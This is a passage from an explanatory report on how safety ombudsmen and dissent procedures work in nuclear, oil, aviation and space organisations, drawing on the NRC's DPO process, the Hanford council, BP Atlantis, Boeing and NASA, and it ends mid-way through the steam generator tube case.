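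After the scandal, South Korea set up a nuclear safety ombudsman. The Asia Business Daily, citing the regulator's figures, reports 115 complaints over about five years from 2016. The complaints led to 1.166 billion won (roughly $1 million) in penalties and fines, and complainants received about 170 million won in rewards. One business had to pay 120 million won after it broke technical safety standards and opened a site for work with penetrating radiation without reporting it.

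These figures show that people used the office and that the regulator acted on some of what they said, but not how many of the 115 complaints were correct or concerned anything as dangerous as the cables. Fines are an awkward measure of safety because it is easier to fine someone for an unregistered site than for a design weakness that breaks no rule. A reward may bring in a report that fear would otherwise have prevented, but may also attract people looking for easy violations.

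### Choosing the investigator

TEPCO's same-day reply in 2000 shows the danger of asking the accused company to investigate itself. The Millstone order required much more independence. Members of the outside organisation had to have no direct, previous involvement in the work it would oversee. The organisation also needed people who could spot technical weaknesses in the company's answers and judge the company's investigations of harassment, and it had free access to the site.

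The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved them. The consultants had to report at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to respond to each recommendation. According to NRC staff at a later briefing, the consultants, the company and the agency held about a dozen meetings from May 1997, all near the plant and open to the public.

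The NRC's commissioners agreed in May 1998 that the company had improved enough to support restarting one reactor, provided that the consultants stayed (NRC, 1999). They lifted the order early the next year. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, Diaz (1999) supported lifting it because the company had kept up a healthy working environment for seven months with little involvement from the consultants. This was a sensible test because a programme that works only while outsiders run it could fail again once they leave.

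But the company had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since it could not sell power from a reactor until the NRC let it restart. Its behaviour before restart therefore could not show how it would behave afterwards. After lifting the order, the NRC sensibly kept the consultants in place and sent its own inspectors to check their work.

### What "substantiated" meant on Atlantis

In 2006, BP hired the firm of Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, as an independent ombudsman to receive and investigate employees' complaints. The best-known complaint came from Kenneth Abbott, a contractor who worked on Atlantis, an oil and gas platform in the Gulf of Mexico. He said the platform lacked engineering documents that its crew needed to run it safely.

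The Associated Press reported that Sporkin's firm had substantiated the complaint in 2009, finding that BP broke its own policies by not having completed engineering documents on board when Atlantis began operating in 2007. BP replied that the investigation concerned project documents and filing procedures and had no bearing on safe operation. It called the problem a minor internal matter that it had already fixed.

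The offshore regulator then carried out a larger investigation. Its staff interviewed 29 people and analysed more than 3,400 engineering drawings and related documents. According to The Maritime Executive's *BOEMRE Releases Report of Investigation on BPs Atlantis Platform* (2011), they concluded that most of the allegations were unfounded. They found that BP had organised, stored and labelled its documents poorly, but saw no evidence that this made the platform unsafe in any specific way.

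Both findings could be correct. Sporkin's firm examined whether BP had followed its own plan for the project, and did not fully audit the platform's documents. The regulator's staff went on to ask whether the faults with the documents had created a danger. It would be misleading to say that the ombudsman had substantiated safety fears or that the regulator had cleared BP of everything.

The regulator's investigators may also have disagreed with each other. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BP Atlantis* records that the office opened an inquiry into the investigation in December 2012, after a complaint from Abbott's lawyers. In a court filing for Abbott's side, Earthjustice wrote that, according to the inspector general's report, structural engineers on the regulator's team fundamentally disagreed with the team's conclusions. The engineers reportedly thought that BP had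 broken regulations and that the platform's dangers needed more investigation. This is one side's reading of the report, written to support its case. If it is accurate, the published conclusions should have included the engineers' disagreement, because readers could not otherwise tell that some of the best-placed experts doubted the findings.

TEPCO's case also shows why an investigator needs to reach a separate finding on each part of a complaint, since one complaint can contain both misconduct and honest disagreement. In September 2002 Japan's regulator gave preliminary results on 29 suspected false reports. Six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, five involved neglect or falsified inspection results, and four reflected a poor attitude to safety. The regulator found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences in technical opinion between TEPCO and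 General Electric.

### Fixing the fault and the career

The Hanford council tried to repair both the safety problem and the complainant's working life, unlike a court hearing a retaliation case. Brock (2013), who had chaired the council since it began, describes its method in *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems*. For each case, the council generally had three members from the company concerned, three from groups that represented employees, three neutral members and a neutral chair.

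The employee and the company first agree to put other proceedings on hold. The council can then stop the conflict from getting worse, for instance by temporarily moving the employee or postponing an appraisal or dismissal. A subcommittee with at least one member from each of the three groups interviews people and reads the documents. If it needs technical experts, all three must agree on who they are. Nobody who took part in the original dispute may help judge it.

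The council makes a recommendation only if every eligible member agrees, and sends it to the employee and the company's president. In the charter, the company has promised to accept recommendations except in unusual circumstances. The employee can reject the recommendation, or leave the process at any time and go to court. A recommendation may change a safety practice as well as the employee's job. In 2010, for example, an independent panel reviewed how a Hanford contractor protected workers from chemical vapours, and the contractor adopted most of its recommendations.

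By Brock's count, the council received about 140 cases over 16 years and accepted about half. In every case it accepted, the company and the employee both agreed to the outcome. A University of Washington account of the first council, which ran until 2003, gives an average cost of $62,000 a case, compared with at least several hundred thousand dollars for most federal whistleblower cases.

The perfect record is less surprising than it looks because the council chose which cases to accept, and about half the people who approached it never entered the process. The company's representatives also had to consent to a recommendation, so the president would rarely receive one that the company was likely to reject. The companies that joined were probably more willing to settle than those that stayed out, which makes the comparison with court cases unreliable. The count comes from the council's own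 records, as reported by its chairman.

The results are still useful. Most of these were bitter disputes that other channels had failed to settle, and bias in the comparison probably wouldn't account for a cost several times lower. But Susan Brechbill, the Department of Energy's chief counsel at Hanford, told Government Executive that the council had handled few cases and perhaps involved too many people, and that hiring Brock as an ordinary mediator might work as well for less money. Brock replied that ordinary mediation had often already failed in these cases. A recommendation backed by both senior managers and respected campaigners gave people more reason to settle.

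Brock's argument is persuasive for a career-threatening dispute, where the employee needs to believe that someone on the panel is on her side, but it is weaker for an urgent hazard. If the relief valve in the invented case might fail tomorrow, an engineer with authority to act should deal with it while the council handles the conflict, rather than waiting for ten people to agree on a fair settlement.

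### After the case closes

A complainant who hears nothing will probably assume that nobody did anything, and her colleagues may decide not to report the next problem. Telling her the result also helps to catch mistakes, because she may be the only person who can point out that the investigator checked the wrong valve. At Hanford, one of the council's employee advocates usually spoke to the complainant at least weekly, so the final recommendation rarely surprised her.

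Retaliation can come long after a complaint, so an investigator who closes the file in March will not see a poor appraisal in November. Someone should therefore compare the complainant's appraisals, pay and duties with those of similar colleagues several times over the following year or two. Confidentiality makes this hard, so the office that already knows the complainant's name has to do the checks.

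Boeing faces this problem with the employees who approve its work on the FAA's behalf, because it pays them and manages their careers. Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of those in a 2021 FAA survey raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. The head of the FAA office that oversees Boeing wrote that the company's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

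In June 2022 Boeing appointed Mark Fava, an aviation lawyer with more than 35 years' experience, as ombudsperson for these employees. Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024) quotes the company's description of him as a neutral, independent third party who advises the employees through a confidential channel. His role resembles that of an organisational ombudsman more than a classical one.

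Boeing has some evidence that fear of retaliation has declined. In a survey it commissioned, 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, compared with 37.1% in an internal survey in 2019. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that 71% of the employees responded. The true share would be about 17% if none of the nonrespondents were worried and about 46% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who fear retaliation may also be wary of a company survey, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. The survey also can't show whether the ombudsperson contributed to any decline.

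SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, alleged that managers had retaliated against two engineers who had insisted that the company re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. One left Boeing. The union wanted to appeal against the treatment of the other, and filed a labour complaint to obtain a report that Boeing had sent to the FAA about the incident. Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation. Whether or not the allegation is true, an employee should not need a separate legal case to see what her employer told the regulator about her complaint.

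The FAA updated its policy on interference with these employees and on how they communicate with the agency in *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024). A direct route to the regulator is important because an ombudsperson appointed by Boeing can advise an engineer but cannot protect her from Boeing as a regulator could.

### Should the company pay?

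The six cases differ most in what could make management act on a complaint.

| Channel | Who paid for it | What could make management act |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone's outside overseers | The company, under an NRC order | The NRC could keep the reactors shut |
| Hanford council | An Energy Department grant at first; companies were also funding it by 2003 | A promise to accept unanimous recommendations, which ended if a company left |
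| BP's ombudsman | BP | Mainly BP's own willingness |
| Boeing's ombudsperson | Boeing | Mainly Boeing's own willingness, though staff can also go to the FAA |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | The state | The regulator's legal powers |
| South Korea's ombudsman | The state | Penalties and fines from the regulator |

A company office has advantages. Its staff can find the right engineer in an afternoon and deal with small problems that a regulator would never get to. Managers may also admit a mistake more readily to someone who won't fine them. Brock attributes much of the Hanford council's success to people speaking more openly when nobody was trying to assign blame.

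But the company can also end the arrangement. In March 2003 Fluor Hanford withdrew from the council to invest in its own safety efforts. The council closed, despite having resolved all 40 of its cases, and took about two years to restart. Fluor may have sincerely believed its own programme would be better, but an office will find it hard to press a large company on an expensive fault if that company can withdraw its funding at any time.

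State funding solves that problem but creates others. Japan's regulator revealed an informant's name, and the Environmental Protection Agency's ombudsman lost control of his cases in a reorganisation. Government control evidently did not secure workers' trust at Hanford either. The Hanford Advisory Board noted widespread dissatisfaction with the complaints programmes of both the Energy Department and its contractors, and said that a significant part of the workforce did not trust them.

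The Millstone arrangement handled this best because the company paid the overseers, but the regulator approved them, received their reports directly and decided when they could leave. This spared the public the cost and gave the overseers easy access, without letting the company dismiss them for an unwelcome report. A regulator could impose the same conditions on an ordinary company ombudsman before a crisis. Workers would still need a way to reach the regulator directly, because some will never trust anyone their employer pays.

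### Keeping a secret and warning others

Confidentiality protects the complainant, but it can also hide the hazard. Brock says no case became a news story once the Hanford council had taken it, and he counts this as a success. It probably was one for the employee, and managers could change a practice without looking as if they had lost. The council's charter still required that any violation of law or regulation be reported, so confidentiality was not supposed to conceal one.

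According to Reef Relief Founders, an environmental group, the BP ombudsman's report on Atlantis was confidential, and passages from it became public through Abbott's court case. The public therefore saw the parts that one side in a lawsuit had chosen. A short official summary in 2009, explaining what the ombudsman had and had not examined, might have spared BP and its critics some of the later argument.

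The inspector general's findings on Atlantis led to a similar dispute. The Washington Post's *Federal investigators suppressed safety concerns with BP Atlantis oil platform, lawmaker says* quotes Congressman Raúl Grijalva as saying that inspectors general should post their findings online automatically. The inspector general's office answered that it wanted to balance privacy with transparency. Both have a point, but these aims often conflict less than they seem to, because other operators need to know about the fault but not who found it.

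In the valve case, the regulator could warn every plant with the same valve that someone had copied a test result, and tell them how to check their own records. It would not have to name the plant, the date or the engineer. If only one plant uses that valve, even this warning would identify her, so the regulator should first ask her what it may disclose. It might also inspect the valve during a routine visit and publish the fault as an inspection finding. If people could die while it waits, it has to issue the warning anyway and protect her job as well as it can.

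The Nuclear Regulation Authority chose to delay in the Chubu Electric case, which was reasonable because the plant was not running and the false earthquake data could not cause an accident before restart. Delay would be much harder to justify for a reactor at full power. In either case, an office can still publish yearly totals showing how many complaints it received and investigated, what kinds of fault it confirmed and how long the repairs took. At a small site even a total can identify someone, so the office may have to combine several sites or years.

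## How staff register technical dissent, and what happens to them

An engineer who thinks a test itself is wrong usually has to argue his case, answer questions about it and then keep working with the people he has contradicted, whereas a worker who reports a copied test figure can leave the rest to an investigator. In the invented valve case, the regulator's engineer doubts the cold-water test, and his manager wants him to sign a letter accepting it. The NRC would let him object once before the letter goes out and again afterwards.

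### Refusing to sign

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects staff who disagree with a technical decision to talk to their supervisor first, and it expects regular, informal discussion to settle most disagreements. If that fails, they can take the matter to another manager under the agency's open-door policy. The NRC's directive on differing professional opinions also preserves their separate right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress.

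An NRC staff member who disagrees with a draft letter can file a non-concurrence, a procedure the agency introduced in 2006, before the letter is final. Lutz and Cole (2025) report in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* that managers must summarise the objection in their own words, and that the dissenter must approve the summary before the matter goes further. This is an easy way to catch misunderstandings. For example, if the managers write that the dissenter wants more cold-water tests, he can tell them that no number of those tests would satisfy him.

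Managers can still issue a document after an employee files a non-concurrence, but the objection goes on record, and people higher up may see it. For example, when NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper on changes to reactor oversight, they noted that they had considered an alternative view raised through a non-concurrence.

### Challenging a decision the agency has made

Once the letter has gone out, he can file a DPO by email. According to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a programme manager then checks that he is challenging an established position and has either tried to settle the matter informally or explained why he hasn't. If he wants to stay anonymous, he can work through a surrogate, who passes questions and answers between him and the reviewers.

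The programme manager then arranges a panel of at least three people who, where feasible, have relevant expertise and come from outside the chains of command of everyone involved. The NRC encourages the filer to suggest panel members, and one of them is supposed to come from his list. That member can't outvote the others but can make sure they look at the steam data.

The panel writes a summary of the issues for everyone to sign, which keeps the dispute from growing during the review. It reads internal documents, interviews staff, and sends its report to the filer and to a senior manager, usually an office director or regional administrator. Lutz and Cole recommend adding a signed summary to the DPO procedure, so either panels had stopped writing one by 2025 or the people Lutz and Cole consulted had a different step in mind.

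The senior manager decides, after consulting anyone else he wants to, and he may run the office whose position is being challenged. The Department of Energy modelled its DPO procedure partly on the NRC's, but it requires a decision-maker who wants to depart from the panel's recommendation to get approval from a senior official. The NRC would do well to adopt this safeguard.

An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can appeal the decision on a differing professional opinion (DPO) to the executive director for operations, a senior career official who chooses how to handle the appeal and makes the final decision. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal. When the case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name, and managers decide what to release.

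### What 47 case files showed

The NRC created the DPO procedure in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and internal panels reviewed it in 1987, 1990, 1994 and 2002. The 2002 panel, which produced *Differing Professional Views or Opinions*, consisted of a chairman from the agency's investigations office, four senior managers and a union representative. The reviewers read the files of all 47 cases since the 1994 review and interviewed 19 filers, panel chairs and panel members.

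At that time a dissenter first filed a "view", which the NRC meant to handle informally, and could then file a formal "opinion". The reviewers found that, in practice, staff were going through a formal process twice. The first stage had a target of 49 days: 5 to appoint a panel, 7 to gather information, 30 to review the case and 7 to decide. Offices often missed the target because they were slow to pass cases to the right office and panel members put their other work first. Filers most often complained that nobody told them what was happening.

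The reviewers recommended a single formal stage, a 120-day limit in all but rare cases, a simple written appeal and one manager for the whole programme. The NRC revised its rules in 2004, but POGO reports that most cases between 2005 and 2013 still took 200 to 300 days.

The reviewers also looked for dissenters who had made a significant contribution to the agency or to public safety. They picked out 16 cases, then dropped three as not significant enough. Six of the remaining filers had already received adequate recognition, and the reviewers recommended awards or letters of commendation for the other seven. So a group made up mostly of managers thought that 13 of the 47 cases, or 28%, had produced something worth rewarding. Members recused themselves from cases they had been involved in, but they may still have been too generous to a programme they wanted to keep, or too hard on people who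 had contradicted their colleagues. Still, 28% seems a good result given that these dissenters were mostly challenging positions their agency had already settled on.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA adopted its current dissent rule after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to POGO, anyone who disagrees substantively with a decision and thinks it is not in NASA's best interests can use the rule. The two sides write a joint document listing the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations, and a manager then decides. In urgent cases, the manager can let them argue their positions in person instead of in writing. A dissenter who loses can appeal up the chain of command as far as NASA's administrator, and at least two disputes have gone that far.

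Writing a joint document can narrow an argument. Once both sides in the valve case agree in writing that nobody has tested the valve in steam, they may find that they disagree only about whether steam matters.

NASA also set up its Engineering and Safety Center in response to the loss of Columbia. The Center can run its own tests on a disputed point, whereas an NRC panel works mainly from documents and interviews. A day of testing on a steam rig might settle a question that three panel members could debate for months. Testing helps less when people disagree about how likely a rare accident is, because nobody can run enough trials to measure how often it happens.

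NASA usually puts a decision on hold while someone contests it. A manager can go ahead anyway, but must acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. This is a sensible compromise for an organisation that launches people into space. The hold matters because an appeal that succeeds after launch does little to protect the crew, and the manager's power to proceed stops a trivial objection from halting a whole programme.

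Nobody can tell how well NASA's system works, because managers settle disputes at the lowest level they can and NASA keeps no central record of them. Nigel Packham, who managed the flight safety office at Johnson Space Center, said that two cases he helped with took between four and seven months. NASA prohibits retaliation against dissenters, but its policy specifies no penalties.

Staff and contractors who are afraid to give their names can use the older NASA Safety Reporting System, set up in 1987 after the Challenger disaster. They mail a report to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see it. Investigators may not try to work out who wrote it, and anyone who finds out by accident must withdraw from the case. People had used the system at least 808 times by July 2020, or about 25 times a year. But anonymity suits hazard reports better than technical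 arguments, because investigators can't easily ask the writer to clarify.

### Why so few people use these procedures

The Project On Government Oversight found that staff at most of the six agencies it examined seldom used the formal procedures. Between 2010 and 2018, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year. The State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats send a message directly to the secretary's policy staff, has averaged five to ten messages a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. A former deputy head of the US Agency for International Development could remember only one use of that agency's channel.

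Many employees told POGO that the procedures were a waste of time or that they feared retaliation. Former senior officials suggested that staff felt able to disagree informally and so didn't need a formal procedure. Low numbers fit both explanations. An agency could find out which is right by asking a random sample of its engineers whether they had disagreed with a safety decision in the past year, and what they had done about it.

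POGO found few public examples of dissent that changed a policy. It relied heavily on interviews and published records because several agencies would not give it even basic figures, and it would have missed successes that agencies kept private. POGO thought procedures like the NRC's, which require the agency to reach a conclusion, were much more likely to lead to identifiable changes than procedures that only pass a message upwards. The State Department normally answers dissent within 60 days, but it can do so by restating its existing position.

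### What the filers reported

In 2013 and 2016, the NRC's Office of Enforcement surveyed people who had used its procedures. It included the results in an internal study of reprisal that circulated in January 2018, the leaked assessment that Utility Dive reported on. The public version, in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), leaves out the number of filers who answered, the response rates and most of the results. The agency said the groups were so small that these figures could identify people.

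Some of the missing figures are available elsewhere. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* gives the 2013 results for non-concurrences. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) used a leaked copy of the study to estimate how many DPO filers had answered. He was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the NRC.

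| People surveyed | How many answered | Response rate | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence filers, 2013 | Withheld | Withheld | 75% poor appraisals; 63% exclusion from work; 25% passed over; 25% verbal abuse |
| DPO filers, 2013 | Probably nine | Withheld | Withheld |
| Non-concurrence filers, 2016 | Withheld | Withheld, but lower than in 2013 | Withheld, but fewer reported worse appraisals than in 2013 |
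| DPO filers, 2016 | Withheld; possibly one | Withheld, but lower than in 2013 | 100% |

Lochbaum's estimate of nine comes from the percentages in the 2013 results, which look like ninths. One person in nine is 11%, and two are 22%. POGO quotes a figure from the same survey that also fits, since the 89% of DPO filers who thought the panel had been timely would be eight out of nine.

In the 2016 survey, the result for every question was either 100% or 0%, as it would be with a single respondent. Lochbaum doubts there was only one, because more than one filer told him privately that they had reported negative consequences. But at a little over three DPOs a year, only about ten cases would have closed during the survey period, 2014 to 2016. POGO and Utility Dive both repeated the claim that all DPO filers suffered for filing, but that claim is based on about ten people at most, and perhaps on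 only one.

### How much a handful of answers can prove

Suppose that n filers, chosen at random, all report harm. The true share of filers who were harmed could be as low as

0.05^(1/n)

before the result became less than a one-in-twenty coincidence. That is 5% if n is 1, 37% if n is 3 and 72% if n is 9. So a unanimous answer from nine people would be strong evidence that harm was common, and a unanimous answer from one person would be evidence of little more than that it happened to him.

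These filers were not a random sample, however, because they chose whether to answer. Let h be the true share of filers who suffered harm, and suppose that people who suffered harm answer with probability a and the others with probability b. The share of respondents who report harm is then

ha ÷ (ha + (1 − h)b).

If 30% of the people surveyed suffered harm, and anger leads 60% of them to respond while only 20% of the others do, 56% of respondents will report harm. If fear reverses the two rates, only 13% will. An outsider who sees only the survey result can't tell which has happened. The fall in response rates between 2013 and 2016, which the NRC could not explain, doesn't help either.

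It is also hard to show that filing a dissent causes a lower appraisal. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general examined claims that managers had marked people down for filing non-concurrences. He confirmed that several filers had received lower scores in their next appraisal, but he could not show that the filing was the reason. To judge that, he would have needed to know how often scores fell for similar colleagues who hadn't filed. If one engineer in five gets a lower score in an ordinary year, then 3 lower scores among 15 filers would be no surprise. An engineer who already gets on badly with his manager may also be more likely both to file and to get a poor appraisal.

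The surveys are better evidence of the form harm takes. Respondents repeatedly reported exclusion from projects, poor appraisals and missed promotions, all of which an agency can look for in its own records. The answers also matter because colleagues may hear the same accounts, and an engineer deciding whether to object will probably give more weight to a colleague's story than to an official assurance. The Office of Enforcement warned against drawing general conclusions about the agency from the results, but also against dismissing the filers' reports because of the results' limits.

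### Asking everyone

The filers' survey left out people who were too frightened to file, but the NRC's surveys of all its staff include them. Nearly 80% of staff typically respond to those surveys, according to Lochbaum.

In these surveys, the share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who thought they could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Neither figure changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

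In 2015 about a third of staff believed that using the non-concurrence or DPO procedures hurt people's careers, and about half didn't know. About 15% would not be willing to use them, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, so about 12% of staff would hold back out of fear. This estimate is much more reliable than anything from the filers' surveys, though it measures fear rather than retaliation.

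One in five employees also reported in 2015 that they had heard of someone who met with a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. This doesn't show how many people met with such a reaction, because hundreds of employees could have heard about the same case. The agency had never asked all staff whether they had suffered reprisal themselves. Adding that question to the next survey would take almost no effort.

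The Office of Enforcement asked other offices and the staff union for reports of reprisal and counted about five in three years. Some may have been duplicates, because one person can complain to several offices. Staff filed an estimated 54 non-concurrences and DPOs in the same period, so even if all five reports came from filers, fewer than one filing in ten led to a report. Retaliation could be rarer than the surveys suggest, or people who believe they were punished for one objection could be reluctant to make another.

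NRC staff who dissent would have some reason to fear retaliation. The 2018 study noted that a grievance might go to the supervisor accused of retaliation, and that the inspector general could refer a case back to the same managers. The agency's harassment policy covered race, sex and other protected characteristics, but not technical disagreement. In 2017 the NRC removed references to one whistleblower law from its staff training because it was unsure whether the law protected its own employees. The federal office that handles retaliation claims told POGO that nobody had tested whether the law on grievances and complaints protects people who use a dissent procedure.

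In response to the 2013 results, an NRC spokesman told Government Executive that a division head had filed a non-concurrence and kept his job. That example offers little reassurance to junior engineers, who have more to lose and fewer allies.

In June 2018 the NRC's executive director agreed in principle to a neutral process for establishing the facts when someone alleged retaliation, but he wanted to approve the details first. By February 2020 the agency had given the job to its human resources office. POGO objected that human resources staff may have helped make the decision under investigation. An investigator from outside the agency would be more convincing, and could probably do the work part-time because there are so few cases a year.

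### The case against dissent procedures

Lutz and Cole's report describes a workshop that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance held in June 2025 for former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. The participants broadly supported DPOs but complained that a case could take years and draw specialists away from work that mattered more for safety. The agency had historically given every DPO the same weight, however small the risk. Managers had told the 2002 reviewers much the same thing.

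DPOs are rare enough that they put little strain on the NRC as a whole. Three cases a year with three panel members each would occupy about nine people, though the work is hard on those nine. Waiting for a panel doesn't delay the original decision, because the NRC has already made it. Non-concurrences are more common and can delay a decision, but managers can handle them without a panel.

Delay also hurts the dissenter. One filer told the 2002 reviewers that taking more than 60 days signals that the issue is unimportant. According to POGO, though, most dissenters in a 2018 survey cared more about whether the procedures worked than about how fast they were.

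The complaint that the process rewards persistence is harder to answer. An engineer who won't drop a weak objection gets a panel, a senior manager's attention and an appeal, while a colleague with a better but more tentative doubt may get nothing. Some workshop participants said that DPOs dragged on because managers lacked the technical knowledge to reject poor ones. But a former branch chief recalled many significant concerns that might have gone unaddressed without the procedure. It seems best to give everyone one full hearing and one appeal, then reopen a case only for new evidence. Dissenters would then gain very little by persisting, and people with tentative doubts could still raise them.

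Lutz and Cole recommend "off-ramps", ways to close a case without sending it further up the agency. Some are plainly sensible. Participants said that some filers only want their view on record and don't want to overturn a decision, in which case the agency can record the view and stop. Lutz and Cole also point to a rule that lets inspectors drop a question about a plant's licence once they determine that it has very low safety significance. The inspectors must write down their reasons and can return to the question if new information appears.

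A rule that lets cases be closed as insignificant would be risky for dissent, because the two sides often disagree about significance itself. An engineer may think a valve matters because it might fail during an accident, while his manager thinks that accident is too unlikely to worry about. If the manager can close the case, he wins the argument by assuming that he is right. Someone outside both men's chain of command should decide whether the issue is significant, and the engineer should be able to appeal against the decision.

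The NRC had already moved some way toward the managers' position. It planned to carry out all 20 recommendations of a 2018 report, which proposed letting decision-makers use a smaller panel, or none, if they thought an extensive review unnecessary. POGO warned that faster reviews might be poorer or less consistent.

The workshop's membership may explain some of its emphasis. Lutz and Cole list 26 former positions for the people they consulted, and 20 of these were commissioner, executive or manager posts. Most of these people had probably spent more time answering dissent than filing it. They are better placed to judge the burden a DPO puts on the agency than the burden it puts on the engineer.

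### The revision of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced a revised Differing Views Program. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the revision aims to significantly reduce the time each differing view takes without compromising safety. It followed from the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, and from Executive Order 14300, which also led to the cuts in the reactor committee's work. The screening, panel and appeal steps described earlier predate the revision, and some may have changed. Lutz and Cole noted in 2025 that the NRC was developing a tool to evaluate the safety significance of differing views, so the new procedures may well sort cases by risk.

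The NRC was also reorganising itself and rewriting much of its rulebook. On 18 September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the agency, wrote to its chairman about these changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They said the reorganisation was complete and the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion (DPO) about the changes, along with managers' responses, and gave the NRC 15 days to reply.

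A short list of filings would be hard to interpret. Staff might have agreed with the changes, settled their objections informally, or decided that it was too risky to be known as a dissenter that year. The filings would be more useful than the count, because Congress could have engineers check whether managers had answered the objections. The NRC could remove the filers' names before sending the filings, although in a small technical office the argument alone may identify its author.

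## Three technical disputes from filing to decision

Surveys of dissenters show how they think an agency treated them, but judging whether they were right requires following particular arguments to the end. Joram Hopenfeld's challenge to the rules on cracked steam generator tubes and Troy Pruett's objection to running a reactor with one backup generator both went through the NRC's DPO procedure. Ellis Unger's appeal over a muscular dystrophy drug went through a different procedure at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

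### Hopenfeld and the cracked tubes

If steam generator tubes like those at Palisades leak badly during an accident, radioactive material can escape through the steam pipes without passing through the containment building. The NRC's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, the 2001 report by the panel that reviewed Hopenfeld's dissent, lists 11 tube ruptures worldwide between 1975 and 2000.

For years American operators had to repair or plug any tube that had lost more than 40% of its wall thickness. The rule suited the corrosion of the time, which thinned tubes evenly. By about 1990 many plants had narrow cracks instead. Inspectors find these by inducing electric currents in the metal and measuring the voltage of the returning signal. This method detects most of the larger cracks but doesn't measure their depth well, so operators had to assume that every crack they found exceeded the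 40% limit. At some plants this meant repairing or plugging thousands of tubes.

The industry proposed using the voltage itself as the test. Among tubes removed from working generators, those with weak signals tended to resist bursting and leak little, which supported the idea. The NRC let the Trojan plant in Oregon use the method in 1992 and issued general guidance in 1995. Tubes with signals below 1 volt, or 2 volts for a wider type of tube, could stay in service.

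Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, first objected in December 1991. He worried that the main steam line, the large pipe that carries steam out of the building, might break. The pressure around the tubes would then fall suddenly, and the shock might open cracks in many of them at once. Cooling water would escape through the broken pipe, and operators might run out of it before they could bring the reactor under control.

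He put the chance of such a break at 1 in 10,000 a year, and assumed that the tubes would leak badly and the operators would fail:

0.0001 × 1 × 1 = 0.0001 a year.

The NRC staff's estimate was 0.0000007 a year, about 140 times lower. They thought the operators would fail only once in 1,000 such accidents.

### The reactor committee as judge

The NRC tried to form an ordinary panel from its own staff, but could not find suitable people whom Hopenfeld would accept. In December 1999, Hopenfeld told the agency in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues* that it had resolved none of his points to his satisfaction. In July 2000, William Travers, the executive director for operations, asked the ACRS to act as the panel.

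The committee formed a panel of four of its own members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three outside consultants to help them. This panel was further from the staff's chain of command than an ordinary DPO panel. But the ACRS had already written to the NRC four times about the tube rules or Hopenfeld's dissent, and panel member T. S. Kress had signed three of those letters as chairman. Hopenfeld raised concerns about the earlier decisions, and the committee promised to limit their influence. He was also concerned about how long the review would take, according to Travers (2000) in *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues*.

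The panel was fairly quick. It met for five days in October 2000 and reported in February 2001, but that was more than nine years after the first filing.

The panel's conclusions were mixed. The NRC staff's 2009 *Resolution of Generic Safety Issue 163 “Multiple Steam Generator Tube Leakage”* describes what the staff did about them.

| Hopenfeld's point | Panel's view in 2001 | What followed by 2009 |
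|---|---|---|
| The shock of a steam line break could damage many tubes | It had merit, and the staff did not contest it | A study found that the shock added little to the effect of the pressure difference |
| A jet from one cracked tube could cut through its neighbour | Unlikely, though the staff should finish their tests | The tests supported the panel |
| Operators would probably fail | The staff's estimate was reasonable if one tube burst, but they had to consider several | The staff relied on the shock and jet studies to dismiss the concern |
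| Tubes were more likely to fail in a severe accident than the staff predicted | The staff had no persuasive case that the tubes would hold | Work continued |
| The staff could underestimate the release of radioactive iodine | The staff's method was not technically defensible | The NRC kept the method after a review rated the issue as low in significance |

Hopenfeld still lost on the main question. The panel concluded that the voltage rule and the accompanying monitoring could adequately protect the public, and called the 1-volt and 2-volt limits conservative. It reasoned that the shock and the severe accidents would threaten tubes under any repair rule, so those threats were not evidence that this rule was inadequate.

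That reasoning is only partly convincing. Both sides agreed that the voltage rule made larger leaks more likely because it left more cracked tubes in service. Nobody could say how much risk the extra cracked tubes added without knowing how a shock would affect them. The panel admitted that it could not calculate the added risk for severe accidents. It accepted the rule as an interim measure and told the staff to study the shock quickly.

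### Was the iodine method safe?

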